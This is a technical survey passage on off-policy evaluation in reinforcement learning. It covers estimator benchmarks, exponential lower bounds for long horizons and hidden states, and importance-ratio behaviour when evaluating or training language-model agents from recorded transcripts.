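Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight environments with episodes of 2 to 1,000 steps and found no overall winner. The 2018 ratio method came within 10% of the best estimator in 19.0% of conditions. Self-normalized per-decision weighting, the best of the pure importance-sampling methods, did so in 4.7%. Fitted Q evaluation, which trains a value model by repeatedly regressing it on the next reward plus its own prediction for the next state, did so in 23.7%. A hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and trajectory weights had the highest share, 30.0%.

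The ratio method was highly competitive on long problems with countable states. On problems where the agent saw only pixels, a suitable kernel was hard to choose and the method could fall behind other models. Long horizons hurt every class of estimator, most of all those that rely on importance weights. But Voloshin and colleagues found that policy mismatch, noise and badly chosen models also mattered, and they rejected the common view that length is the main cause of poor results. Their study did not include DualDICE or minimax weight learning. Uehara and colleagues compared those two with the 2018 method and minimax Q-function learning on Cartpole, and minimax Q-function learning had the lowest error.

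Fu and colleagues (2021) then built a harder test, *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, using simulated control tasks. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the target policies were snapshots saved during training at exponentially increasing intervals. Besides accuracy, the benchmark measures regret, the value lost when the estimates are used to choose a policy. *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the benchmark's robot tasks are difficult because their data come from mixed sources and the target policies are less likely to share states and actions with the records. The behaviour policy also has to be estimated from the logs, which puts methods that need action ratios at a disadvantage, according to *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023). DICE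 estimators had particular trouble with high-dimensional states, though BestDICE did much better than DualDICE and minimax weight learning.

A comparison in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) confirms the difficulty but not the ranking. Biswas, Li and Zhu ran three DICE estimators 100 times in each of six environments, four of them tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated policy value. Reward scales differ between environments, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

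| Environment | DualDICE | GenDICE | BestDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, fully observed | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 |
| Simulated, partially observed | 0.126 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Open a door | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 |
| Open a drawer | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Press a button | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Turn a faucet | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 |

In the first environment, GenDICE's error was about 450 times BestDICE's, but GenDICE had the lower error in the other five. The comparison tested a new method by Biswas and colleagues, which had the lowest error in five of the six environments, so the baselines may have received less tuning. Fitted Q evaluation again did well, predicting the value of individual states more accurately than minimax Q-function learning with a fixed kernel, whose error was about 1.5 to 30 times as large across the six environments. The discount factor was 0.9, which makes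 the effective horizon only 10 steps, so length is unlikely to explain the large errors.

The door task also shows that a small spread can be misleading. DualDICE's squared error averaged 0.641 over the 100 runs, with a standard error of 0.008, so a single run's squared error was typically within about 0.08 of that average. Nearly every run must have missed the true value by about 0.8. If the misses were all in the same direction, as seems likely, the estimates varied by only about 0.05 from run to run, and almost all of the error was bias.

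### Merging states that earn the same reward

Ignoring details of the state that do not affect the reward can improve the overlap. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, give the example of an ant-like robot in a U-shaped maze. Its state has 29 dimensions, including the angles of its limbs, but the reward depends only on its position. Two policies rarely put the limbs in the same configuration, but they may follow nearly the same path, so keeping only the two position coordinates makes their records far more comparable.

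Pavse and Hanna proved that merging states in this way cannot increase the variance of the true ratio. The ratio for a merged group is the average of the original ratios over the recorded visits to that group, so merging only removes variation within groups. In their small example, two states that earn the same rewards have ratios of about 0 and 100, and the merged state has a ratio of 1.

Each action must earn the same reward in every state of a group. To guarantee that an ordinary ratio method can learn the merged ratio without bias, the states must also lead to the other groups with the same probabilities, and the target policy must act identically in all of them. The ant's limbs affect where it goes next, so grouping its states by position alone violates the condition on transitions. None of the four robot tasks in the study met these two additional conditions. BestDICE with merged states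 still had a lower error than ordinary BestDICE for a given number of records, and its results depended less on the learning rates. However, the error curves use the best settings found for each method, chosen by comparing estimates with the true score, which an evaluator would not know in practice.

### Noticing a bad ratio

The true weights $w(s,a)$ average 1 over the records if the records cover everything the target policy does, and less than 1 if they do not. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* uses this property to restrict the candidate weights. An evaluator can also average the estimated weights before any rescaling and treat a result far from 1 as a warning. Methods that force the average to 1 pass this check automatically, and so do the useless weights in the two-chain example.

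The balance condition allows a stronger check, because the true ratio gives zero loss for every test function, including those not used in training. The evaluator can set some records aside and measure the loss on them with new functions, such as an indicator for one part of the environment or one stage of the task. In the two-chain example, an indicator for the first state of the first chain would reveal the error, because the weighted flow into that state is twice the state's own weight. With an indicator for the whole of a long chain, the inflow would exceed the weight by only a small fraction, because the two policies act alike after the first action and all later flows balance. The evaluator can also refit the ratio with another kernel or a larger test class. If the estimated score moves by more than its standard error, the interval is too narrow.

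Disagreement between estimators is another warning sign, since weights, value models and fitted models of the environment should all give the same score when they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because Uehara and colleagues showed that minimax weight learning and minimax Q-function learning give identical answers when both use the same linear features, even if those features are poor. It is therefore more useful to compare methods that describe the state differently.

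The evaluator cannot tell from any of these checks which settings to trust. Biswas and colleagues tried several criteria that need only the records, and none reliably identified the most accurate version of their estimator. Even a few fresh runs can help, because their errors do not depend on the ratio model. For example, ten passes in ten runs would be enough to reject the interval from 0.49 to 0.51.

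## When exponential growth cannot be removed

Weighting states works because many routes lead to the same state, so an evaluator can average over them. In some problems only one route leads to each state, and in others the records lack something that the target policy's score depends on. For several of these problems, researchers have proved that no estimator can avoid exponential growth.

### A state that contains its own history

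Any environment becomes Markov if the state includes everything that has happened so far, as the transcript of a language-model agent does. But this choice of state removes the benefit of state weighting. By the identity that Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved, the state ratio times the current action's ratio equals the average trajectory weight of the records that reach that state and action. If the state contains the history, $s_t$ and $a_t$ already determine every action ratio up to step $t$, and therefore the weight $W_t$. There is nothing left to average:

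$$W_t = \mathbb{E}_b\big[W_t \mid s_t, a_t\big] = w_t(s_t)\,\rho_t.$$

The state-based weight equals the trajectory weight, so it has the same exponential variance. Better methods of learning the ratio cannot help, because even the exact ratio has this variance. Zhang and Jiang (2024) point out in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* that fitted Q evaluation is affected too, because its usual guarantees assume a bounded state ratio.

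How much states recur depends on how much of the history they contain. Suppose the state in the 60/40 example contains only the last nine actions. The product of the earlier ratios averages 1, so the weight of a reward is the product of the remaining ten ratios. Its mean square is $1.04^{10}$, or 1.48, at both step 10 and step 500. If the state contains all the actions, the mean square at step 500 is about 330 million.

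### The lower bound for trees

The identity shows that one family of methods fails, but a different kind of estimator might still succeed. To test this, Jiang and Li derived a Cramér-Rao bound, which is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. For a single unknown parameter $\theta$ of the environment, a target value $v(\theta)$ and $n$ independent records, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \ge \frac{v'(\theta)^2}{n\,I(\theta)}, \qquad I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(\tau)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2\right].$$

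$I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the records respond to a change in $\theta$. If an estimator is unbiased for every $\theta$, its average must change whenever $v(\theta)$ does. The estimator uses only the records, so its average can change only if their probabilities change. When a change in $\theta$ moves the value a lot but hardly affects these probabilities, the estimate has to vary greatly with small differences in the data, which gives it a high variance. Neither $v'(\theta)$ nor $I(\theta)$ depends on how the estimator works, so the bound applies to any method, including importance sampling and value models, as long as it is unbiased.

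In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li apply the bound to what they call a discrete tree. Each state is a history, so states branch and never merge. Observations and actions are discrete, and the only reward comes at the end. The unknown parameters are the probabilities of each next observation $o$ after a history $h$ and an action $a$.

A record provides information about these probabilities only if it passes through $h$ and $a$, which happens with probability $p_b(h,a)$. An error in them affects the target's value in proportion to $p_\pi(h,a)$. Each branching point therefore contributes $p_\pi(h,a)^2/p_b(h,a)$ times the variance of the value of the next state. Adding these contributions gives the larger of the two limits that Kallus and Uehara compared:

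$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \ge \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s_0)\big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_b\Big[W_t^2\;\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big)\Big]\right),$$

where the last state includes the final score. The squared trajectory weight appears even though nobody assumed importance sampling. It measures how scarce the relevant records are compared with how much they matter to the target policy. The doubly robust estimator with a perfect value model has exactly this variance, so nobody can prove a higher limit for trees.

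The bound falls if the evaluator assumes that several histories lead to the same state, because records of all of them then provide information about the same probabilities. Jiang and Li started without this assumption because every assumption in an evaluation makes its result less credible.

A biased estimator can avoid the bound, but it may not be useful. For example, on a pass/fail task, an estimator that always answers 0.5 has no variance and is never wrong by more than 0.5. To rule out useful biased estimators, researchers construct two environments with different correct answers but nearly identical records.

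Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between A and B. In one environment the agent passes only if it always picks A, and in the other it never passes. The target policy always picks A, so it scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. If the behaviour policy picks at random, only about one record in a million contains 20 A's, and all other records look the same in both environments. With 100,000 records, there is a 91% chance that none contains 20 A's. In that case, any estimator gives the same answer in both environments, so it is off by 0.5 or more in at least one of them. The Cramér-Rao formula can greatly understate this difficulty. It gives zero here because the environment adds no randomness.

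### An exact value model with exponential error

A value model might fill such gaps by generalizing from recorded situations to missing ones. The simplest kind, a linear model, describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, called features, and predicts the remaining score as a weighted sum of them. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies this approach under two favourable assumptions, that the true value function of every policy is exactly linear in the features and that the records cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression then needs only a modest number of samples for a one-step task, but the paper proves that for $T$ steps any algorithm can need on the order of $(d/2)^T$ samples to estimate the value with a small constant error.

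The construction has $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The special state never appears in the records, which show every ordinary state equally often with each of two actions. One action leads to the next step's special state, and the other to the corresponding ordinary state. An agent that starts in the special state stays in special states whatever it does.

The features of the special state are the sum of the $m$ ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by $\sqrt m$. These ordinary states all have the same value for that action, so a linear model has to give the special state $\sqrt m$ times that value. Taking the first action in an ordinary state gives no immediate reward and leads to the next special state, so the action's value equals the next special state's value. Each step back from the end therefore multiplies the special state's value by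 $\sqrt m$.

At the last step, the ordinary states give rewards of 1 or −1, with an average of $r_0$. After $T$ multiplications, the value of the first special state is $r_0\,m^{T/2}$. The target policy starts in that state, so its score is 0 in an environment where $r_0 = 0$ and 1 in an environment where $r_0 = m^{-T/2}$. The records from the two environments differ only in the average reward at the last step. The average of $n$ such rewards has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting the difference takes about $1/r_0^2 = m^T$ samples. With 20 features and 10 steps, the average to be detected is 0.00001, and detecting it takes about 10 billion samples.

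A single new run would settle the question, because the special states give fixed rewards that add up to exactly 0 or 1. The difficulty comes entirely from the records, which cover every direction in the feature space but none of the states that the target policy visits. The state ratio therefore has no finite bound, so the result is consistent with the polynomial guarantees for state weighting.

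The records in this theorem are separate transitions drawn at each step, and no single policy would have produced them. Wang, Foster and Kakade also proved an exponential lower bound for records that come from one fixed policy, but under a weaker assumption about which value functions are linear.

They describe two stronger assumptions that avoid the problem. One is that the features one step ahead under the target policy are similar to those in the records. Let $C_t$ be the largest ratio, over all feature directions, of the average squared feature one step ahead to the average in the records. Their bound on the squared error of least-squares evaluation contains the product of all the $C_t$. If every $C_t$ is 1.1, the product is about 14,000 after 100 steps, so even a small mismatch is harmful if it persists. If no $C_t$ exceeds $1 + 1/T$, the product stays below 2.72 for any number of steps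 $T$.

The other assumption is policy completeness. An algorithm that works backwards repeatedly replaces its estimate with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Completeness requires the updated estimate to be linear in the features whenever the original is, even if the original is wrong. The construction violates this. If the estimate for the next special state is 0.01 too high, the update raises the estimates for the current special state and the ordinary states by 0.01 each, but a linear function that raises the ordinary states by 0.01 must raise the special state by $0.01\sqrt m$. The features can represent the true values but not the update of a wrong estimate, so fitting a linear function to that update magnifies the error. With completeness and good feature coverage, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the horizon. Completeness is much harder to justify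 than a correct value model, because it also restricts how the environment's transitions relate to the features.

### Environments that forget

Often an environment has a compact state, but the evaluator cannot see it. Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, give the example of a health app that sends prompts to its users. A user's mood affects the response and carries over from one prompt to the next, but the app does not record it. Including the whole history in the state would bring back the trajectory weight. Hu and Wager instead assume that the effect of earlier states fades over time. Under either policy, each step shrinks the difference between any two starting distributions to at most $e^{-1/t_0}$ times its previous size, where $t_0$ is the mixing time.

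A reward then depends mainly on recent actions, so their estimator weights it by the last $k+1$ action ratios only:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n(T-k)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}\big(\rho_{t-k}\cdots\rho_t\big)^{(i)}\, r_t^{(i)}.$$

Ignoring earlier actions causes a bias of at most order $e^{-k/t_0}$. If no action ratio exceeds $e^\zeta$, the variance is at most of order $e^{\zeta k}/(nT)$ when $k$ is small compared with $T$. A longer window reduces the bias and increases the variance. The best choice of $k$ grows with the logarithm of $nT$ and gives a mean squared error of order

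$$(nT)^{-2/(t_0\zeta + 2)}.$$

Longer records now reduce the error, because each one contains more windows. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the mixing time $t_0$ rather than with the length of the record. Suppose the target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time, so $\zeta = \log 2$. Halving the typical error then takes about 10 times as much data if $t_0$ is 2, about 490 times if it is 10, and about 60,000 times if it is 20. With fully observed states and bounded ratios, halving the error takes four times as much data.

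Hu and Wager also proved that no estimator can achieve a faster rate under these assumptions alone. In their difficult case, a hidden counter usually rises by one when the agent acts and returns to the bottom when it does not. Only the top level affects the reward. The target policy always acts and reaches the top fairly often, but the behaviour policy acts with probability $e^{-\zeta}$, so each additional level makes the top rarer by that factor in the data it collects. Part of the difficulty is poor coverage, which would remain if the counter were visible, but an estimator could then achieve a faster rate.

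The method estimates the long-run average reward of an environment in which the effects of past actions fade. Many tasks graded pass or fail only at the end do not meet this condition, because one early mistake, such as deleting a necessary file, can decide the result hundreds of steps later.

### Inferring the hidden state

If an environment does not forget, the observations may still contain enough information about its hidden state. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, use what happens next as a substitute for the state. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) They look for a function $g$ of the next few observations and actions, $F$, whose average in each hidden state $s$ equals the target's value there:

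$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[g(F) \mid s\big] = V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose a hidden state is either good, with value 1, or bad, with value 0, and the next observation identifies it correctly 80% of the time. Setting $g$ to 4/3 after a "good" observation and −1/3 after a "bad" one makes its average equal the state's value, since $0.8 \times 4/3 - 0.2 \times 1/3 = 1$ and $0.2 \times 4/3 - 0.8 \times 1/3 = 0$. If the observation is right only 51% of the time, keeping the same averages requires values of 25.5 and −24.5, which makes the estimate much noisier.

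In practice, the evaluator cannot check averages within hidden states. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues replace them with a condition that uses only recorded quantities, where $H_t$ is a short stretch of history before step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma\,g(F_{t+1})\big) - g(F_t) \,\big|\, H_t\big] = 0.$$

The condition contains only one action ratio. It identifies the right score only if a suitable $g$ exists, which requires futures that carry enough information about the hidden state. Histories must also be informative enough that errors in different hidden states cannot cancel after every history, and the behaviour policy must cover the hidden states that the target policy visits.

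In a test on Cartpole with noise added to the observations, using 1,000 records of 100 steps, the method had a lower mean squared error than either importance sampling or a method that treated each noisy observation as the full state. The main theory covers policies that use only the current observation, with an extension to policies with short memories. The resources required can grow exponentially with the lengths of the history and future windows, so the method helps most when short windows are enough.

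Their error bound has no explicit term that is exponential in the horizon, but it depends on the size of $g$, which Zhang and Jiang showed in 2024 can itself grow exponentially. For example, one valid choice of $g$ is the sum of future rewards times the product of all future action ratios, which is importance sampling again. To guarantee a smaller $g$, Zhang and Jiang introduced outcome coverage, which requires the futures in the records to distinguish the hidden states well enough to represent the target's values.

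A second condition, belief coverage, concerns the past. A belief is the probability of each hidden state given a history. If every history implies a belief of 50% good and 50% bad, the evaluator cannot use the records to distinguish an error in the good state from an opposite error in the bad one. Belief coverage requires the recorded beliefs to vary enough to match the target policy's average belief. When both conditions hold with fixed constants, and the function classes are rich enough, the bound on the error of the total score grows with the square of the horizon.

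*A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu, 2026) relaxes the coverage requirement by using the distance between beliefs. Two histories may have no observation in common and still imply nearly the same belief. If the functions that determine the value change only slightly when the belief changes slightly, the evaluator can treat such histories as near-repetitions of one state. Under this condition, Zhu's bounds reduce the exponential growth in both horizon and memory length.

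### Policies with memory

The guarantees so far mostly concern target policies with little or no memory. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, proved that a target policy with a long memory can be exponentially hard to evaluate even if the evaluator knows the environment completely. In their example, an agent chooses L or R at each step and passes if its last choice is L. Two target policies both choose L until the last step, when one chooses L and scores 1 and the other chooses R and scores 0. They behave identically after any history that contains an R. If the behaviour policy chooses at random, only about one record in $2^T$ contains the all-L history that distinguishes them.

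This result applies to algorithms that query the target policy only on recorded histories, as importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and state weighting do. An evaluator who can also run the policy on other histories can solve the example by simulating the policy in the known environment. When the environment is unknown, Zhang and Jiang fit a model to the records by maximum likelihood and run the target policy inside it. They proved polynomial error bounds for two cases, given suitable coverage. In one, each observation alone carries enough information about the hidden state. In the other, that information may be spread over several future steps, and the behaviour policy has no memory, but the target policy can still depend on the whole history.

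The candidate models also need the right kind of hidden state, because a model class can include a model that predicts every observation correctly and still be too flexible to learn from. Suppose the true environment has one hidden state before the last step, but every candidate model stores the full list of past actions. One candidate predicts the same observations as the true environment, and another differs only after an unbroken series of R's. Both fit the records equally well until that series appears, which takes about $2^T$ random records. If the target policy always chooses R, the second candidate gives the wrong score.

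Zhang and Jiang conjectured that off-policy evaluation is intractable when the behaviour policy has memory and only a longer stretch of the future reveals the hidden state. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) proved an exponential lower bound for this case. The proof uses two candidate environments with at most two hidden states per step. The behaviour policy needs only three memory labels and takes each of three actions at least a sixth of the time. All the coverage constants stay fixed as the horizon grows. The target policy has no memory and scores 1/4 in one environment and 3/4 in the other, yet any estimator with an error of at most 1/8 needs exponentially many records, even with unlimited computation and free access to the target policy.

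A month later, *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) gave another exponential lower bound for behaviour policies with memory. Observations can reveal the current hidden state after the environment has overwritten the evidence that would distinguish between candidate environments. Good coverage of hidden states is therefore not enough by itself to avoid exponential growth, even when there are few of them.

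### Conditions and growth

The table shows how the number of records needed for a fixed error grows with the horizon $T$, for a score scaled to between 0 and 1. "Bounded" means the bound does not increase with $T$.

| What the evaluator can rely on | What is missing | Growth in the records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring visible states, few enough to count; bounded state and action ratios | Nothing further | At most proportional to $T$ |
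| Bounded action ratios | Recurring states | Exponential for unbiased estimators, if the policies keep differing and the environment keeps adding randomness |
| Exact linear value model; even coverage of features | Coverage of the target's states | Up to $(d/2)^T$ |
| The same, with policy completeness | Coverage of the target's states | Polynomial |
| An environment that forgets; bounded action ratios | A visible state | None with $T$ for a long-run average, but exponential in the mixing time |
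| Outcome and belief coverage; suitable function classes; memoryless policies | A visible state | Polynomial |
| The target policy's choices on recorded histories only | A target policy without long memory | Up to about $2^T$ |
| A correct class of models; good coverage; a memoryless behaviour policy | A visible state and a memoryless target policy | Polynomial |
| A correct class of models; good coverage | A memoryless behaviour policy and observations that each reveal the hidden state | Exponential in the worst case |

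## Reusing records of language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses each action from the whole transcript so far, so its state contains its history and state ratios are no better than trajectory weights. An evaluator who wants to score a new agent from an old agent's transcripts can still multiply the action ratios, shrink them and accept some bias, or skip the correction and look only at the new agent's next step. Researchers have rarely tested reweighting for evaluating such agents, but they routinely compute the same ratios when training language models, and those measurements show how the ratios behave.

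### Ten nats in 10,000 tokens

An agent's action is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The trajectory weight is therefore the same whether the evaluator counts steps in tokens or in tool calls. Only the tokens that the agent writes affect the weight, because the probabilities of text returned by tools cancel. *TeamTR* (2026) proves that divergence adds up over the tokens of a message just as it does over steps.

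Suppose the two agents' next-token distributions differ by 0.001 nats on average. This is a small difference. Two agents would differ by this much if they agreed exactly on 19 tokens out of 20 and, on the twentieth, one chose between two options 60/40 and the other 50/50. Over 10,000 tokens the divergence adds up to

$$L = 10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10 \text{ nats}, \qquad \exp(L) \approx 22{,}000.$$

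Reweighting starts to become reliable at about 22,000 recorded episodes, according to Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size law. A cautious evaluator would want many more, because this threshold is also the middle of a wide range. By comparison, 300 fresh runs of a pass/fail task would bring the standard error below 3 percentage points.

Many agents write more than 10,000 tokens. In one training run described in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into tasks for agents, episodes took about 25 to 35 turns of roughly 1,100 tokens each. If the agents differ by 0.001 nats per token, then over 30,000 tokens $L$ is 30 nats and $\exp(L)$ is about 10 trillion. With 1,000 records of that length, an evaluator would need the agents to differ by well under 0.00023 nats per token.

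The evaluator also needs the probability that the old agent gave to every token it wrote, and logs often lack it. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) describes this problem in training, where the version of the model needed to compute the probability ratio may no longer be available. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that the reported probabilities may then differ from those that produced the token. Discarding tokens also reduces coverage, because the old agent can never write a discarded token that the new agent might choose. In the extreme case, sampling at temperature 0, the model always takes its most likely token, so the records show only one action per situation.

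### The ratios measured in training

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the trainer makes the tokens of good responses more likely. Writing long responses is slow, so many systems continue training while responses are being written. The responses then come from a slightly older version of the model, and the trainer corrects for this with importance ratios. It uses them to estimate the direction of an update, but the same ratios are used to estimate a score. Conditions are unusually favourable for this correction because the two policies are versions of one model only a few updates apart. Two separately trained agents should usually differ more.

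In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using responses up to ten updates old, and tracked the effective sample size of the whole-response weights. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, and the model's accuracy then fell sharply, even though they capped every weight at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than any other cap or mask they tried. In a tool-use task with up to 12,000 tokens and five tool calls per episode, training with capped weights collapsed at a lag of only two updates.

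Their remedy was to take smaller training steps when the effective sample size falls and to use a baseline that reduces the variance. On the tool-use task, this matched training on fresh responses (27.8% against 26.7% on a mathematics exam) and took 169 GPU hours instead of 420. An evaluator cannot take smaller steps, because the difference between the old and new agents is already fixed.

The ratios can differ from 1 even when the model has not changed. Most laboratories sample with fast inference software and train with other software, and the two round their calculations differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in a token's probability was small but the largest could reach 1.0, which means that one program assigned a token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near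 0. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace much of the problem to BF16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. Switching to FP16, which has eight times the precision, brought the two sets of probabilities much closer together.

The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the ratios on such a model after training. Their figures imply a mean squared ratio of about 23 for a single token, almost all of it from rare, very large values. The 60/40 example takes 80 steps to reach that figure. An evaluator who computes the old and new agents' probabilities with different software would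 add this noise to the real difference between the agents.

Li and colleagues compared the two causes directly by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 updates. One sampler used current but coarsely rounded weights, and another kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives the final test accuracy.

| Correction | Rounded weights | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
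| Token ratios capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Best correction tested | 46.5% | 32.0% |
| Training on fresh samples | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Corrections could handle the rounding error, which stayed about the same size throughout training, but not a gap that grew with every update. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model with old weights, the effective sample size of the ratios fell below half by update 11, and from that update on, the corrected training diverged from training on fresh samples.

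Training can fail even when the effective sample size is high. *ScienceIDE* reports values between 0.95 and 0.98 of the batch throughout a run in which the reward collapsed, so the collapse probably had another cause. A high value is also less reassuring if it refers to tokens rather than whole episodes. For token ratios, 0.95 corresponds to a mean squared ratio of about 1.05. If every token contributed that much independently, the mean squared weight of a 1,000-token response would be about $10^{22}$.

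### What the corrections give up

The most common correction weights each token only by its own ratio. Yu and colleagues explain that this corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it, which still follows the old policy's distribution. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore describes token ratios as biased but low in variance, and the full product of ratios as unbiased but high in variance. It proposes a cumulative ratio, which works like per-decision weighting and so would help little when the only reward comes at the end.

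Trainers also cap large ratios or set them to zero, for single tokens or for whole responses. In the 10,000-token example, suppose every episode scores 1, so the true average is 1. Capping the trajectory weights at 8 gives an average estimate of about 0.06, and setting weights above 8 to zero gives about 0.04. These corrections can be good enough for training, where an update only has to point in roughly the right direction, but an evaluator needs the value itself. Even in training, *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that they sometimes only postponed the collapse.

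GSPO, a training method from Alibaba's Qwen team, shrinks the weight according to the length of the response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define it as

$$s = W^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. They chose it because changes in a few tokens can make the full product fluctuate wildly, and because responses of different lengths would otherwise need different limits. GSPO clips $s$ at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, whereas the older method GRPO, which uses token ratios, had limits of 0.2 and 0.27 in the same experiments. The narrow range is less strict than it looks. For a 10,000-token response, it allows the total probability to fall by a factor of 20 or rise by a factor of 55. GSPO still clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, and it trained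 more efficiently.

A token ratio varies more than GSPO's average but far less than the full product. Token ratios can therefore be described as low in variance even though Zheng and colleagues blame them for adding noise.

For evaluation, length normalization removes nearly all of the correction. A 10,000-token record with a full trajectory weight of 22,000 gets a GSPO weight of 1.001, so the reweighted average is almost exactly the old agent's score. *ReSPO* (2026) notes that a short response and a long one can receive the same GSPO weight even when their full weights differ exponentially. For example, a 100-token response with a full weight of 1.1 also gets about 1.001.

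A more adjustable method raises each weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the effective sample size above a target. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this method on responses 32 updates old averaged 44.4% on five mathematics tests, against 42.3% for the next-best method. They also proved that the tempered weights, once normalized, are the correct weights for a blend of the two policies, proportional to $\pi^\alpha b^{1-\alpha}$. In the 10,000-token example, keeping the effective sample size at half the number of records requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.19. The estimate would then have a reasonable variance but describe an agent much closer to the old one than to the new one.

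### Scoring the next step of a recorded transcript

Evaluators often avoid weights. They show the new model a recorded transcript up to some point, let it produce one step, and compare that step with the recorded one or have a grader judge it. This method takes little compute, requires no probabilities and works with closed models. It suits narrow questions, such as whether a new model still deletes a file in a situation where the old one did. But it measures behaviour in situations that the old agent reached, which the new agent may rarely reach.

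A simple bound shows how far next-step agreement can support a claim about whole episodes. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose that after any history the agents' next-step distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in this sense. Let the agents run side by side with their random choices coordinated so that they agree as often as possible. As long as their histories are the same, they choose different actions with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If they never separate, they get the same score, and if they do, their scores differ by at most 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected scores therefore satisfy

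$$|v_\pi - v_b| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon.$$

The bound $T\varepsilon$ is uninformative once $T$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, because the scores cannot differ by more than 1. At that length the sharper bound is about 0.63, which is too weak for most purposes, and some pairs of agents differ by that much. For example, if the old agent never makes a fatal mistake and the new one makes one in 1% of its steps, they agree on 99% of next steps, but after 100 steps the old agent scores 1 and the new one 0.37.

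A bound based on KL divergence stays below 1 for longer episodes than the bound $T\varepsilon$, which adds up a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the distributions of whole episodes is at most $\sqrt{L/2}$, where $L$ is their KL divergence in nats. If each token contributes 0.001 nats, this bound reaches 1 after 2,000 tokens. The same divergence at every token guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.022, so $T\varepsilon$ reaches 1 after 45 tokens.

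Both are worst-case bounds and can be far too pessimistic. Two agents that phrase the same command differently have a large $\varepsilon$ but may pass equally often. An evaluator cannot establish this from next-step agreement without knowing which differences matter later.

Token-level training relies on the same approximation, because it adjusts each next token but keeps the old policy's text before it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the resulting error. The classical bound multiplies the shift in the preceding text by the change in the next token and sums over all positions, so it grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For 4,096 tokens, a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token and a reward of at most 1, it allows an error of 1,677. The paper's tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with more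 detailed assumptions about the divergence, still more than the reward's whole range.

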